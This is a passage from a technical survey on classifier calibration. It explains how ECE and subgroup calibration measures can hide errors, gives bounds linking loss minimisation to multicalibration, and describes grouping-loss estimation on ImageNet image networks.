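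This classifier would pass the check that exposes a constant confidence, because its AUROC is about 0.66 and predictions with higher confidence are more often right within each group. But its confidences are not comparable between the groups. Predictions for A at 0.7 and for B at 0.9 are both right 80% of the time. If a clinic accepted predictions above 0.8 and sent the rest to a doctor, it would accept those predictions for B and send the ones for A to a doctor.

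The shifts must keep $q$ between 0 and 1. With two equal groups, the shift at confidence $s$ can be no larger than the smaller of $s$ and $1 - s$, so group A in the table is at the limit at 0.9. With unequal groups, the smaller one can have a larger error. The shifts must also balance as probabilities. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead used equal and opposite shifts in the log-odds, so the errors in their artificial data cancelled only approximately.

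Perez-Lebel and colleagues give a version for continuous scores in which the error can follow almost any pattern. Each input is a number $x$ drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero. The score $s$ for the positive class is the same for $x$ and $-x$, and no other input has that score. The true probability is a freely chosen function $h(s)$ for positive $x$ and $2s - h(s)$ for negative $x$. These two values average to $s$, and since $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely, the classifier is calibrated.

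The only restriction is that both values must lie between 0 and 1, so $h(s)$ must lie between $2s - 1$ and $2s$. For the classifier to also have the best possible accuracy, both values must be on the same side of 0.5 as the score. At a score of 0.7, for example, the true probabilities could then both be 0.7, or be as far apart as 0.5 and 0.9.

They also show how this could arise in a neural network. The last layer of a network with two classes multiplies a list of features $x$ by a list of weights $\omega$, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability. If the features change in a direction $\omega_\perp$ perpendicular to $\omega$, the sum stays the same and so does the score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues let the true probability depend on this ignored direction:

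$$q(x) = s(x) + \psi(\omega_\perp^T x)\,\min\bigl(s(x),\, 1 - s(x)\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the score for the positive class and $q$ is that class's true probability. The function $\psi$ takes values between −1 and 1 and is odd, meaning that $\psi(-t) = -\psi(t)$. For instance, if $\psi(t)$ is 1/2 for positive $t$ and −1/2 for negative $t$, then at a score of 0.7 the true probability is 0.85 on one side and 0.55 on the other. The features follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with the position along $\omega_\perp$ independent of the score. Positive and negative shifts are therefore equally likely at every score, and they cancel.

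Further training on the same data would remove the simplest version of this error. When the last layer's weights minimise the negative log-likelihood, the remaining errors are uncorrelated with every feature. In the example with 1/2 and −1/2, the errors are correlated with the ignored direction, so giving that direction some weight would lower the negative log-likelihood. The error could persist if the shift changed sign several times along the direction, making the correlation zero. It could also appear if the network was trained on data from a different source, where the ignored direction did not matter.

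### Every calibrated classifier averages over something

One can also start with the true probabilities and average them, instead of starting with confidences and adding errors as the recipe does. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove that a predictor of a yes-or-no outcome is perfectly calibrated if and only if the inputs can be grouped so that each prediction equals the average outcome in its input's group. If the outcome is whether the classifier's answer is correct, this result covers every classifier with a population ECE of zero.

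The four kinds of input in the last table are equally common and have true probabilities of 0.8 and 1.0 in group A, and 0.6 and 0.8 in group B. Different ways of merging them give different confidences, all perfectly calibrated:

| Inputs that share a confidence | Resulting confidences | ECE | VECE by group | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those of the same kind | 0.8 and 1.0 for A, 0.6 and 0.8 for B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
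| A's 0.8 with B's 0.6, and A's 1.0 with B's 0.8 | 0.7 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All of A, and all of B | 0.9 for A, 0.7 for B | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| All inputs | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first row is the ideal classifier and the last is the constant predictor, which Gupta and colleagues describe as the two extremes of their result. Every row has an ECE of zero, so a zero ECE shows that each confidence is an average of true probabilities, but not which inputs were averaged.

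Gupta and colleagues also point out that nobody can achieve perfect calibration in practice. Even the constant predictor needs the true overall accuracy, which can only be estimated from a finite sample. If the 1,000 questions above produced 712 correct answers instead of the expected 700, a confidence of 0.712 would have a population ECE of 0.012. The errors of about 0.25 on easy and hard questions would hardly change.

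### Zero VECE with a large ECE

VECE can miss errors in the same way as ECE, because it averages over all the confidences at each value of $V$. Theorem 5.2 of Kelly and Smyth, the converse of the earlier result, shows that there are classifiers and variables for which VECE is 0 and ECE is $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2K}$.

For this proof, they place the confidences at the two ends of the possible range. Half are spread evenly between $1/K$ and $1/K + \alpha$, and the other half between $1 - \alpha$ and 1. Accuracy is $\gamma$ for every confidence and every value of $V$, and confidence is again independent of $V$. With $K = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.04$, the figures are:

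| Range of confidence | Average confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.55 | +0.43 |
| 0.96 to 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.55 | −0.43 |
| All predictions | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.43. But at every value of $V$, both kinds of prediction are equally common, so average confidence is 0.55, the same as accuracy, and VECE is 0. The ECE again approaches 0.45 as $\alpha$ shrinks.

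A VECE of zero is therefore weak evidence of calibration when the variable is irrelevant. If $V$ were the last digit of a patient's record number, and that digit were unrelated to confidence or accuracy, VECE would be zero for any classifier whose average confidence equals its overall accuracy.

Both measures can be zero at once while the confidence is wrong for every input. Take the table with confidences 0.7 and 0.9 and reverse the shifts at 0.9:

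| Confidence | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Accuracy equals confidence in each row, so ECE is 0. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.8 in each group, so VECE by group is also 0. Yet each of the four combinations of group and confidence has an error of 0.1. In group A, predictions at 0.7 and 0.9 are right equally often, so confidence carries no information about whether a prediction is right. Detecting these errors requires comparing accuracy with confidence in each combination.

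### When all the errors have the same sign

Errors can cancel only if the classifier is overconfident in some cases and underconfident in others. Kelly and Smyth call a classifier consistently overconfident with respect to a variable if its average confidence exceeds its accuracy at every value of that variable, and consistently underconfident if its average confidence is below its accuracy at every value. By Theorem 5.4, ECE and VECE are equal if a classifier is consistently over- or underconfident with respect to both its confidence and $V$.

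The proof is short. If every gap is negative, taking absolute values just reverses the sign of each one. The average of the gaps is then the same however we group the predictions, because it always equals overall accuracy minus overall average confidence. For a consistently overconfident classifier,

$$\text{ECE} = E[S] - P(\hat{Y} = Y) = \text{VECE}$$

One of Kelly and Smyth's networks predicted people's incomes from census records. It was right 79.1% of the time, but its confidence was close to 100% for people of all ages. Its ECE and its VECE by age were both 20.67%.

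ECE and VECE can be equal even when the error differs between subgroups. Suppose a classifier's confidence is always 0.9, and its accuracy is 0.88 in group A and 0.52 in group B, which is equally large. Overall accuracy is 0.70, so ECE is 0.20. Accuracy minus confidence is −0.02 in group A and −0.38 in group B, so VECE is also 0.20. ECE matches the average size of the group errors, but it does not show that nearly all of the error is in group B.

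If we lower every confidence to 0.7, ECE falls from 0.20 to 0. The gaps become +0.18 in group A and −0.18 in group B, so VECE falls only from 0.20 to 0.18. The classifier still gives both groups the same confidence, but their errors now have opposite signs and cancel in the ECE. At least part of the error must appear in the ECE when average confidence is well above accuracy, but if the two are equal, some underconfident subgroup must offset any overconfident one. If someone has adjusted a classifier's confidences to match its overall accuracy, a low ECE is therefore a reason to suspect cancellation and check subgroups.

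Subgroup errors can still cancel when a reliability diagram lies entirely below the diagonal, because the theorem also requires every subgroup to be overconfident. Suppose confidence is 0.9 throughout, and accuracy is 0.98 in group A and 0.62 in group B, which are equal-sized. Overall accuracy is 0.80, so the classifier appears overconfident by 0.10, which is its ECE. But accuracy minus confidence is +0.08 in group A and −0.28 in group B, so VECE is 0.18.

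A more direct test is to compare VECE with the absolute difference between overall accuracy and average confidence. VECE is never smaller than this difference, and it is larger exactly when some values of $V$ have positive gaps and others have negative gaps. In the last example, the difference is 0.10 and VECE is 0.18, so the gaps have both signs. With limited data, random variation can produce gaps of both signs, so a small excess is not evidence of real cancellation.

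## How large the hidden error can be

### The limit at each confidence

When a classifier has an ECE of zero, the hidden error can be only so large, depending on the classifier's confidence. The limits below for confidence levels and subgroups come from short calculations based on the definition of perfect calibration, not from a published source.

Take all the inputs with confidence $s$. Their true probabilities $q$ lie between 0 and 1 and average to $s$. The average absolute error is largest when every $q$ is at one of the two extremes, so that a share $s$ of the predictions is certain to be right and a share $1-s$ is certain to be wrong. The confidence is off by $1-s$ for the first kind and by $s$ for the second, which gives an average of

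$$s(1-s) + (1-s)s = 2s(1-s)$$

No other arrangement gives a larger average, because for every $q$ between 0 and 1

$$|q - s| \;\le\; q(1-s) + (1-q)s$$

The right side is the straight line joining the errors at $q=0$ and $q=1$, and the V-shaped graph of $|q-s|$ never rises above that line. Since $q$ averages to $s$, the right side averages to $2s(1-s)$.

| Confidence | Largest possible average absolute error |
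|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 |

The average absolute error in the cancer example is 0.4. It would reach the limit of 0.48 if 60 of the 100 patients were certain to have cancer and the other 40 were certain not to.

For a classifier with many different confidences, the limit is the average of $2s(1-s)$ over its predictions. A simpler limit is $2a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy. It holds because $2s(1-s)$ is concave, so its average is at most its value at the average confidence, which equals $a$ when calibration is perfect. A perfectly calibrated classifier that is right 95% of the time therefore has an average absolute error of at most 0.095. Its VECE cannot exceed 0.095 either, whatever the variable, because grouping inputs can cancel errors but cannot increase them.

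The limit of 0.5 is higher than the $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2K}$ that Kelly and Smyth reached with $K$ classes. In their construction, accuracy never falls below $1/K$. With that floor, the extremes for $q$ are $1/K$ and 1, and the same calculation gives a limit of

$$\frac{2(1-s)\left(s - \frac{1}{K}\right)}{1 - \frac{1}{K}}$$

This is largest when $s$ is halfway between $1/K$ and 1, where it equals $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2K}$. Their value is therefore the maximum for any classifier whose $q$ is never below $1/K$. A classifier that always chooses the most probable class meets this condition, because the largest of $K$ probabilities that sum to 1 is at least $1/K$.

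A trained classifier can do worse than guessing on some inputs. One trained only on X-rays of adults might mistake the growth plates in children's bones for fractures and be wrong about most healthy children. If accuracy within subgroups can fall below chance, the maximum hidden error is 0.5 for any number of classes. A two-class classifier reaches this maximum if its confidence is 0.5 on every input and it is always right on one half of the inputs and always wrong on the other.

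### Small subgroups

The error in a single subgroup can be much larger than the average. Suppose a subgroup makes up a share $w$ of the inputs at confidence $s$. Its accuracy cannot be below 0, so its overconfidence cannot exceed $s$. The other inputs set a second limit. Even if the classifier is right about all of them, they contribute correct predictions amounting to only $1-w$ of the total. Calibration requires a share $s$, so at least $s - (1-w)$ must come from the subgroup. Dividing by $w$ gives the subgroup's lowest possible accuracy, and subtracting that from $s$ gives

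$$\text{overconfidence} \;\le\; \min\left(s,\; \frac{(1-s)(1-w)}{w}\right)$$

At a confidence of 0.9, the limits are:

| Subgroup's share $w$ | Lowest possible accuracy | Largest overconfidence | VECE, subgroup against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

A perfectly calibrated classifier can thus be wrong about every input in a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the inputs to which it gives 90% confidence. In each row, it is right about all the other inputs and underconfident about them by 0.1. At confidence $s$, a classifier cannot be underconfident about any subgroup by more than $1-s$, so only overconfidence can be severe when confidence is high.

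High confidence shrinks the average error because a calibrated classifier makes few mistakes when its confidence is high. But calibration determines only the number of mistakes at each confidence, so they can all fall in the same subgroup. Among 10,000 scans with a confidence of 0.99, we expect 100 mistakes. If those mistakes are all 100 of the scans from one clinic, the classifier's confidence is too high by 0.99 for that clinic and too low by 0.01 for everyone else. The average absolute error is only about 0.02. Raising the confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 shrinks the largest subgroup that can always be wrong from a tenth of the inputs to a hundredth, but increases the error within it from 0.9 to 0.99.

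A similar limit applies across all confidences. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, a subgroup that makes up 20% of inputs has an error rate of at most 25%, because even if every error fell in that subgroup, the errors would make up only a quarter of it. This holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated.

### How training limits the error

These extreme classifiers are possible, but ordinary training works against them. If confidence is too high for one group and too low for another, adjusting each group's confidence separately would lower the loss, the penalty that training minimises. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) derive a bound from this observation in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*.

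They consider a score $f(X)$ that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome $Y$ from features $X$. Each person also belongs to a group $A$, which the features need not include. The calibration gap compares the score with the actual outcome rate among people who share both score and group:

$$\text{cal}_f(A) = E\Bigl[\,\bigl| f(X) - P(Y=1 \mid f(X), A) \bigr|\,\Bigr]$$

The benchmark is the best predictor that knows the group, $f^*(x,a) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x, A=a)$. If $L(f)$ is the expected loss of the score and $L^*$ that of the benchmark, the difference $L(f) - L^*$ is the excess risk. Theorem 2.3 states that

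$$\text{cal}_f(A) \;\le\; 4\sqrt{\frac{L(f) - L^*}{\kappa}}$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the loss function. For the squared loss, $(f-Y)^2$, it is 1. The theorem applies to any score, however someone obtained it. If the excess risk is small, the score is close to calibrated within the groups, even if nobody told the training algorithm about them.

The argument for squared loss has three steps:

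1. The excess risk equals the average squared distance between the score and the benchmark, $E[(f - f^*)^2]$.
2. Among people with the same score and group, the outcome rate is the average of $f^*$. Their gap is therefore the average of $f^* - f$, in which errors of opposite sign can only cancel.
3. An average absolute value is never larger than the square root of the average square.

Together these give $\text{cal}_f(A) \le \sqrt{L(f) - L^*}$, so squared loss does not need the factor of 4. All of the excess risk could fall on one group, so the bound for a group with share $p$ is weaker:

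$$\text{gap within the group} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{L(f) - L^*}{p}}$$

In an earlier example, the confidences were 0.7 and 0.9, and the true probability of a correct prediction was 0.1 higher than the confidence in group A and 0.1 lower in group B. Measured against whether each prediction is correct, these confidences have an expected squared loss of 0.15. The best predictor that also uses the group has a loss of 0.14. The excess risk is therefore 0.01, and its square root, 0.1, equals the size of the error in each group.

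In the example, a hidden error of 10 percentage points for every input raises the loss only from 0.14 to 0.15. With an excess risk of 0.0025, the average gap is at most 0.05, but a group that makes up 1% of the population could still have a gap of 0.5.

More data reduces the gap slowly. Liu and colleagues construct a problem in which the excess risk after training on $n$ examples is of order $1/n$, but the calibration gap is at least of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ with a probability that does not shrink as $n$ grows. A hundred times as much data reduces this lower limit only tenfold. In a variant whose smallest group has share $p$, the gap is at least of order $1/\sqrt{pn}$.

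Multicalibration requires calibration within every subgroup of a chosen collection, whose subgroups may overlap, and can need even more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that reducing the error to $\varepsilon$ in every group takes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ examples if the number of groups may grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, compared with about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for overall calibration. Halving the error then takes about eight times as many examples, rather than four times. For a fixed list of groups, the rate remains $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

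### Evidence from trained models

Nobody can compute the excess risk of a real model, because the benchmark $f^*$ is unknown. Liu and colleagues varied factors that should affect excess risk, such as the amount of training data, and measured how calibration within each group changed. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability.

Their main dataset, Adult, has census records for 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They divided the scores into ten ranges and compared outcome rates between men and women and between racial groups. Even when the model did not receive the group as a feature, the 95% confidence intervals for the groups' outcome rates overlapped in every range. The intervals also overlapped in most or all ranges for groups based on age, education, working hours, and race and gender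 combined.

They also measured how much the outcome rate at a given score changes once the group is known. For a perfectly calibrated score, this difference equals the calibration gap. The difference fell as they added training data, approaching zero for race, and rose when they removed features, as the theorem predicts. However, when a group is small, overlapping intervals are weak evidence that the rates are equal.

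The second dataset covers 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict whether they will reoffend within two years. The scores were largely calibrated by gender, race and age, except in score ranges with too few people to tell. The difference by race shrank with more training data, while the difference by gender stayed at about 0.03. These estimates are noisier because the dataset is about a sixth the size of Adult.

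A low group error depends on the model having a low loss. Kelly and Smyth's overconfident income network, which used the same Adult data, had a squared loss of about 0.21. Reporting a constant confidence equal to its accuracy, 0.79, would have lowered the loss to about 0.165. The excess risk was therefore at least 0.04, so the bound permits a gap of 0.2 or more, consistent with the network's large error by age.

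Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested more than 1,000 models on five datasets of tabular records. For simple neural networks, correcting for particular groups brought no statistically significant improvement on most of the datasets. Still, on MEPS, a US survey of medical spending, one type of network had an overall ECE of 0.022 and an ECE of 0.106 in its worst group. Sampling noise probably explains part of the difference, since the dataset has only about 10,000 records and the worst of many groups is likely to be one whose error was overestimated by chance.

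Image and language models had more room for improvement. In five of six experiments, the corrections reduced the worst group's error, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for an image model on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue scans. Models in commercial use can also have excess risk. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGrad* that such a correction lowered the negative log-likelihood for 88.7% of more than 120 models at Meta.

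### Minimising loss over large networks

Liu and colleagues' bound is useful only for a model close to the best possible predictor. The theorem in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) instead requires only that a network's loss be close to the lowest that any network of its size can reach.

The theorem covers all groups that a small network with $k$ nodes can identify from the input and the score, which could include women over 65 with a score above 0.8. A predictor is multicalibrated to within $\gamma$ if, for every such group, the signed gap multiplied by the group's share $w$ is at most $\gamma$ in absolute value. For any $\alpha > 0$, a network with $n$ nodes whose squared loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum for its size is multicalibrated to within $\sqrt{\alpha + \varepsilon}$, except for at most $(k+2)/\alpha$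 values of $n$.

The proof starts from a network that violates this condition for some group, with a weighted gap of $\beta$. Shifting the predictions for that group by $\beta$ lowers the squared loss by at least $\beta^2$. A network with $k+2$ more nodes can make this shift, because it can contain the original network, the small network that identifies the group, and two nodes that keep the output between 0 and 1. If the original was near the minimum loss for its size, the minimum for the larger size must be lower by more than $\alpha$. Because the loss lies between 0 and 1, drops this large can occur at only a limited number of sizes.

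For example, with $k = 98$, $\alpha = 0.0025$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the weighted gap is at most 0.05 for all but 40,000 network sizes. Adding a small penalty for each node to the loss can also avoid the exceptional sizes. However, a weighted gap of 0.05 still allows an actual gap of 0.1 in a group that makes up half the population, and 0.5 in one that makes up a tenth.

The theorem assumes enough data and computing power to find a network near the minimum, and Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that fairness follows automatically. The theorem concerns what networks can represent and does not show that the usual training algorithms find such a network. It also does not extend to every kind of model. For example, the logistic regression model with the lowest loss may not be calibrated even overall.

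In *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025) report that minimising the loss was often not enough in their experiments on tabular, image and text data. They also correct a model with small decision trees that use its score and the group memberships. They prove that if a second round of this correction would lower the squared loss by at most $\varepsilon$, the multicalibration error is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, apart from a rounding term. This reduction in loss, unlike the excess risk, can be estimated on held-out data.

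### Where the bounds fail

More data and larger networks cannot make up for missing features. For squared loss, Liu and colleagues split the excess risk into three parts. The first comes from not finding the best model of the chosen type, and the second from that type being too simple. The third is the average variance of $f^*$ between people who have the same features but belong to different groups:

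$$E\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(f^*(X, A) \mid X)\bigr]$$

No predictor that uses only $X$ can reduce this part. In the cancer example, suppose the two halves of the patients come from different hospitals but have identical records, which do not name the hospital. The best prediction from the record is 0.6 for everyone, while the true probabilities are 1.0 and 0.2. The variance is 0.16, and its square root, 0.4, is the full hidden error. Leaving race and gender out of the Adult model did little harm, which suggests that the other features carried most of the relevant information. The theorem of Błasiok and colleagues has the same limitation, because it covers only groups that a network can identify from the input.

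Both theorems also give weak bounds for small groups. With an excess risk of 0.0025, the first bound exceeds 1 for any group that makes up less than 0.25% of the population, so it rules out nothing.

Both theorems assume that loss and calibration are measured on the same population. If a hospital uses a model on patients unlike those in the training data, a low training loss does not guarantee a low calibration error for them. Calibration can worsen even if only the mix of patients changes. For example, the earlier classifier with a confidence of 0.9 is always wrong about a tenth of its inputs and always right about the rest. If that tenth grows to three tenths, accuracy falls to 0.7 and the ECE rises from 0 to 0.2, although the classifier's confidence and accuracy within each group have not changed.

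## Grouping loss, the error that calibration error leaves out

Grouping loss measures how much the true probability of being correct varies among inputs that receive the same confidence. ECE misses this variation because it compares averages. Grouping loss comes from the theory of proper scoring rules, which penalise each prediction separately.

### The Brier score

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a prediction, based on its confidence and whether it was correct. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared difference

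$$(s - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. At confidence 0.7, a correct prediction costs 0.09 and a wrong one costs 0.49. A classifier's score is its average penalty, so lower is better. This is the squared loss from the previous section, measured against whether each prediction is correct.

If a prediction is correct with probability $q$, its expected penalty is

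$$q(1-s)^2 + (1-q)s^2 = (s-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Only the first term depends on the confidence, and it is zero when $s = q$. A scoring rule is proper if the expected penalty is always lowest when the confidence equals the true probability. The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood are both proper. The absolute difference $|s - y|$ is not proper, because when $q = 0.7$, for example, its expected value keeps falling as $s$ rises and is lowest at a confidence of 1.

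Since the Brier score squares each error before averaging, an overconfident prediction cannot offset an underconfident one. But the score also includes the term $q(1-q)$, which no classifier can avoid. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that a Brier score of 0.15 could come from a classifier with ideal probabilities on an unpredictable task, or from one with poor probabilities on a task where near-certainty is possible.

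### Three parts of the score

Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, separate these possibilities. Let $c$ be the accuracy among inputs with the same confidence, $c = E[q \mid S]$. For the Brier score, their decomposition is

$$E[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{E[(S-c)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{E[(c-q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{E[q(1-q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

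where $Y$ is 1 if the prediction is correct. To derive it, write $S - Y$ as $(S-c) + (c-q) + (q-Y)$ and square. The cross terms average to zero, because $c - q$ averages to zero at each confidence and $q - Y$ averages to zero for each input.

Calibration loss is the squared counterpart of the population ECE, and one is zero exactly when the other is. Irreducible loss is the Brier score of a classifier whose confidence always equals $q$. Grouping loss lies between them. Since $c$ is the average of $q$ at each confidence, grouping loss is the variance of $q$ among inputs with the same confidence, averaged over all confidences:

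$$\text{GL} = E[\operatorname{Var}(q \mid S)]$$

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) describes it as the information lost when a classifier compresses an input into a score.

Suppose a classifier gives every input a confidence of 0.7, and the true probability is 0.6 for half of the inputs and 0.8 for the other half:

| Inputs | $q$ | Calibration loss $(s-c)^2$ | Grouping loss $(c-q)^2$ | Irreducible loss $q(1-q)$ |
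|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.6 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Half | 0.8 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The Brier score is 0.21 = 0 + 0.01 + 0.20. The grouping loss of 0.01 looks small because it is a squared quantity. Its square root, 0.1, is the root-mean-square distance between $q$ and the accuracy at the same confidence. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, that accuracy equals the confidence, so the confidence is typically off by 10 percentage points.

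Some authors, including Kull and Flach, define the Brier score as a sum over all classes, which ranges from 0 to 2. With two classes, an error in one probability means an equal and opposite error in the other, so every term doubles and the example becomes 0.42 = 0 + 0.02 + 0.40. Kull and Flach note that other authors halve this score. All figures below use the single-probability version, which ranges from 0 to 1.

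An example from Kull and Flach shows how the parts behave when calibration is imperfect. Two models estimate the probability of the positive class for eight inputs. Both give 0.9 to the first four, whose true probabilities are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The last four each have a true probability of 0.5, and one model gives them 0.3 while the other gives 0.4.

| Estimates | Brier score | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss |
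|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.250 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.188 |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.235 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.188 |

The second model is better only because its calibration loss is lower. Its grouping loss is the same, because grouping loss depends on which inputs share an estimate, not on the estimate's value.

The Brier score alone cannot separate grouping loss from irreducible loss. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80% right. It is wrong exactly when it confuses minutes with hours. Anyone who knew about the confusion could predict every mistake, so the Brier score of 0.16 is all grouping loss. If each answer instead had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the score would still be 0.16, but all of it would be irreducible loss.

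Meteorologists had been splitting the Brier score into parts since the 1970s, but Kull and Flach note that none of the earlier decompositions referred to the loss of the best possible model. Those decompositions therefore combine grouping loss and irreducible loss in a single term, called refinement loss.

### A lower bound from regions

One cannot determine $q$ for an input from a single outcome, so one cannot compute the variance of $q$ directly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues instead estimate averages of $q$ over regions, which are sets of similar inputs. The average of $q$ in a region is the classifier's accuracy there, which one can estimate by counting correct predictions.

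For any division of the inputs into regions $R$, the variance at each confidence splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(q \mid S) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(E[q \mid S, R] \mid S\bigr)}_{\text{between regions}} + \underbrace{E\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(q \mid S, R) \mid S\bigr]}_{\text{within regions}}$$

The between-region part depends only on region accuracies. Neither part can be negative, so the between-region part is a lower bound on grouping loss. For example, suppose two equal regions at confidence 0.7 have accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8. The between-region part is then 0.01. If half of the inputs in the first region have $q = 0.5$ and half have 0.7, and the second region is split equally between 0.7 and 0.9, the full grouping loss is 0.02, twice the between-region part.

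The bound is only as good as the regions, and an irrelevant division gives a bound of about zero. To find regions that differ in accuracy, Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the inputs according to whether some feature exceeds a threshold. Their procedure for a trained network has four steps:

1. Divide the test predictions into two halves with the same distribution of confidence.
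2. Sort the predictions in each half into 15 equal-width confidence bins.
3. In each bin of the first half, fit a tree that separates correct predictions from wrong ones as well as possible. The features are the outputs of the network's next-to-last layer.
4. In the second half, measure the accuracy in each of the tree's regions and compare it with the accuracy of the whole bin.

The second half is necessary because the tree searches for differences in accuracy and will find some that arose by chance. These tend to disappear on new data.

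### Correcting for sampling and binning

Even on new data, the measured accuracies of regions differ by chance, and squaring turns these differences into apparent grouping loss. If the true accuracy is 0.7 everywhere and a bin has many regions of 30 predictions each, the between-region variance averages about 0.21/30 = 0.007. This is as large as the final estimates for several of the networks described below.

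Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the bias. For a bin with $n$ predictions and accuracy $\hat c$, and regions with $n_j$ predictions and accuracy $\hat\mu_j$, the corrected value is

$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}(\hat\mu_j - \hat c)^2 \;-\; \left[\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,\frac{\hat\mu_j(1-\hat\mu_j)}{n_j - 1} - \frac{\hat c(1-\hat c)}{n-1}\right]$$

Suppose a bin has 100 predictions in two regions of 50, with 30 correct in one and 40 in the other. The uncorrected variance is 0.01, and subtracting the correction of about 0.002 gives an estimate of about 0.008.

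Binning also tends to inflate the estimate of grouping loss, although it makes calibration error look smaller. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.65 and the other half 0.75, and $q$ equals the confidence in every case. There is no grouping loss, but $q$ has a variance of 0.0025 within the bin, which a tree could capture. To remove the inflation, Perez-Lebel and colleagues fit a smooth curve of accuracy against confidence and subtract the variance of that curve within each bin. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with 15 bins, the inflation is at most about 0.001, but it can be larger when accuracy changes steeply within a bin.

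They subtract this full amount even if the tree hasn't captured it, so the result can be negative. In a simulation where they knew $q$, the corrected estimate was slightly below the true grouping loss once the regions were small enough, while the uncorrected estimate was much too high.

A grouping diagram shows the same comparison by adding points to a reliability diagram for the accuracies of the regions in each bin, usually two regions of equal size. The further apart the two points are, the greater the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues grey out a region when the accuracy of its bin lies within the region's 95% confidence interval, since chance could explain the difference.

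### Image networks on unfamiliar pictures

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 15 types of image network that other researchers had trained on the 1.2 million training pictures of ImageNet-1K. The first test set was ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. They allowed the tree at most one region for every 30 predictions in a bin. The table shows six of the 15 networks:

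| Network | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Lower bound on grouping loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT B-16 | 30.1% | 0.044 | 0.019 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| Inception | 27.3% | 0.200 | 0.006 |
| GoogLeNet | 23.3% | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| ResNet-18 | 20.4% | 0.057 | 0.010 |
| AlexNet | 12.6% | 0.063 | 0.003 |

The estimated grouping loss exceeded the calibration loss for only two of the 15 networks, ConvNeXt Tiny and GoogLeNet. After a standard correction reduced ConvNeXt Tiny's calibration loss to 0.000, its estimated grouping loss was 0.039. A calibration loss that rounds to 0.000 implies an ECE of at most about 0.02, but the typical error in the confidence was at least 20 percentage points. In the grouping diagram, the corrected network was strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in the other.

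More accurate networks tended to have more grouping loss. This may partly be because the maximum possible grouping loss was lower for the less accurate ones. The maximum is $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy, which gives 0.11 for AlexNet and 0.21 for ConvNeXt Tiny. But accuracy does not explain all of the variation, since among the larger versions of these networks, ViT L-16 and ResNet-152 were both right about 27–28% of the time, yet their estimated grouping losses were 0.044 and 0.020.

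Some of the affected subgroups seem recognisable. The regions Perez-Lebel and colleagues looked at appeared to differ in how realistic the pictures were or in the type of rendition. They also compared the renditions directly and found that, at similar confidence, the networks were right more often than average on sketches and less often on embroidery, cartoons and tattoos.

They repeated the test on ImageNet-C, which contains artificially corrupted versions of the 50,000 ImageNet-1K validation pictures, and on the original validation pictures. In ImageNet-C, they used the most severe level of corruption and tried two versions, one with added snow in every picture and one with a randomly chosen corruption for each picture. The medians below are calculated from their published values for all 27 network versions:

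| Test pictures | Range of accuracy | Median estimate | Largest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 13–35% | 0.013 | 0.055 |
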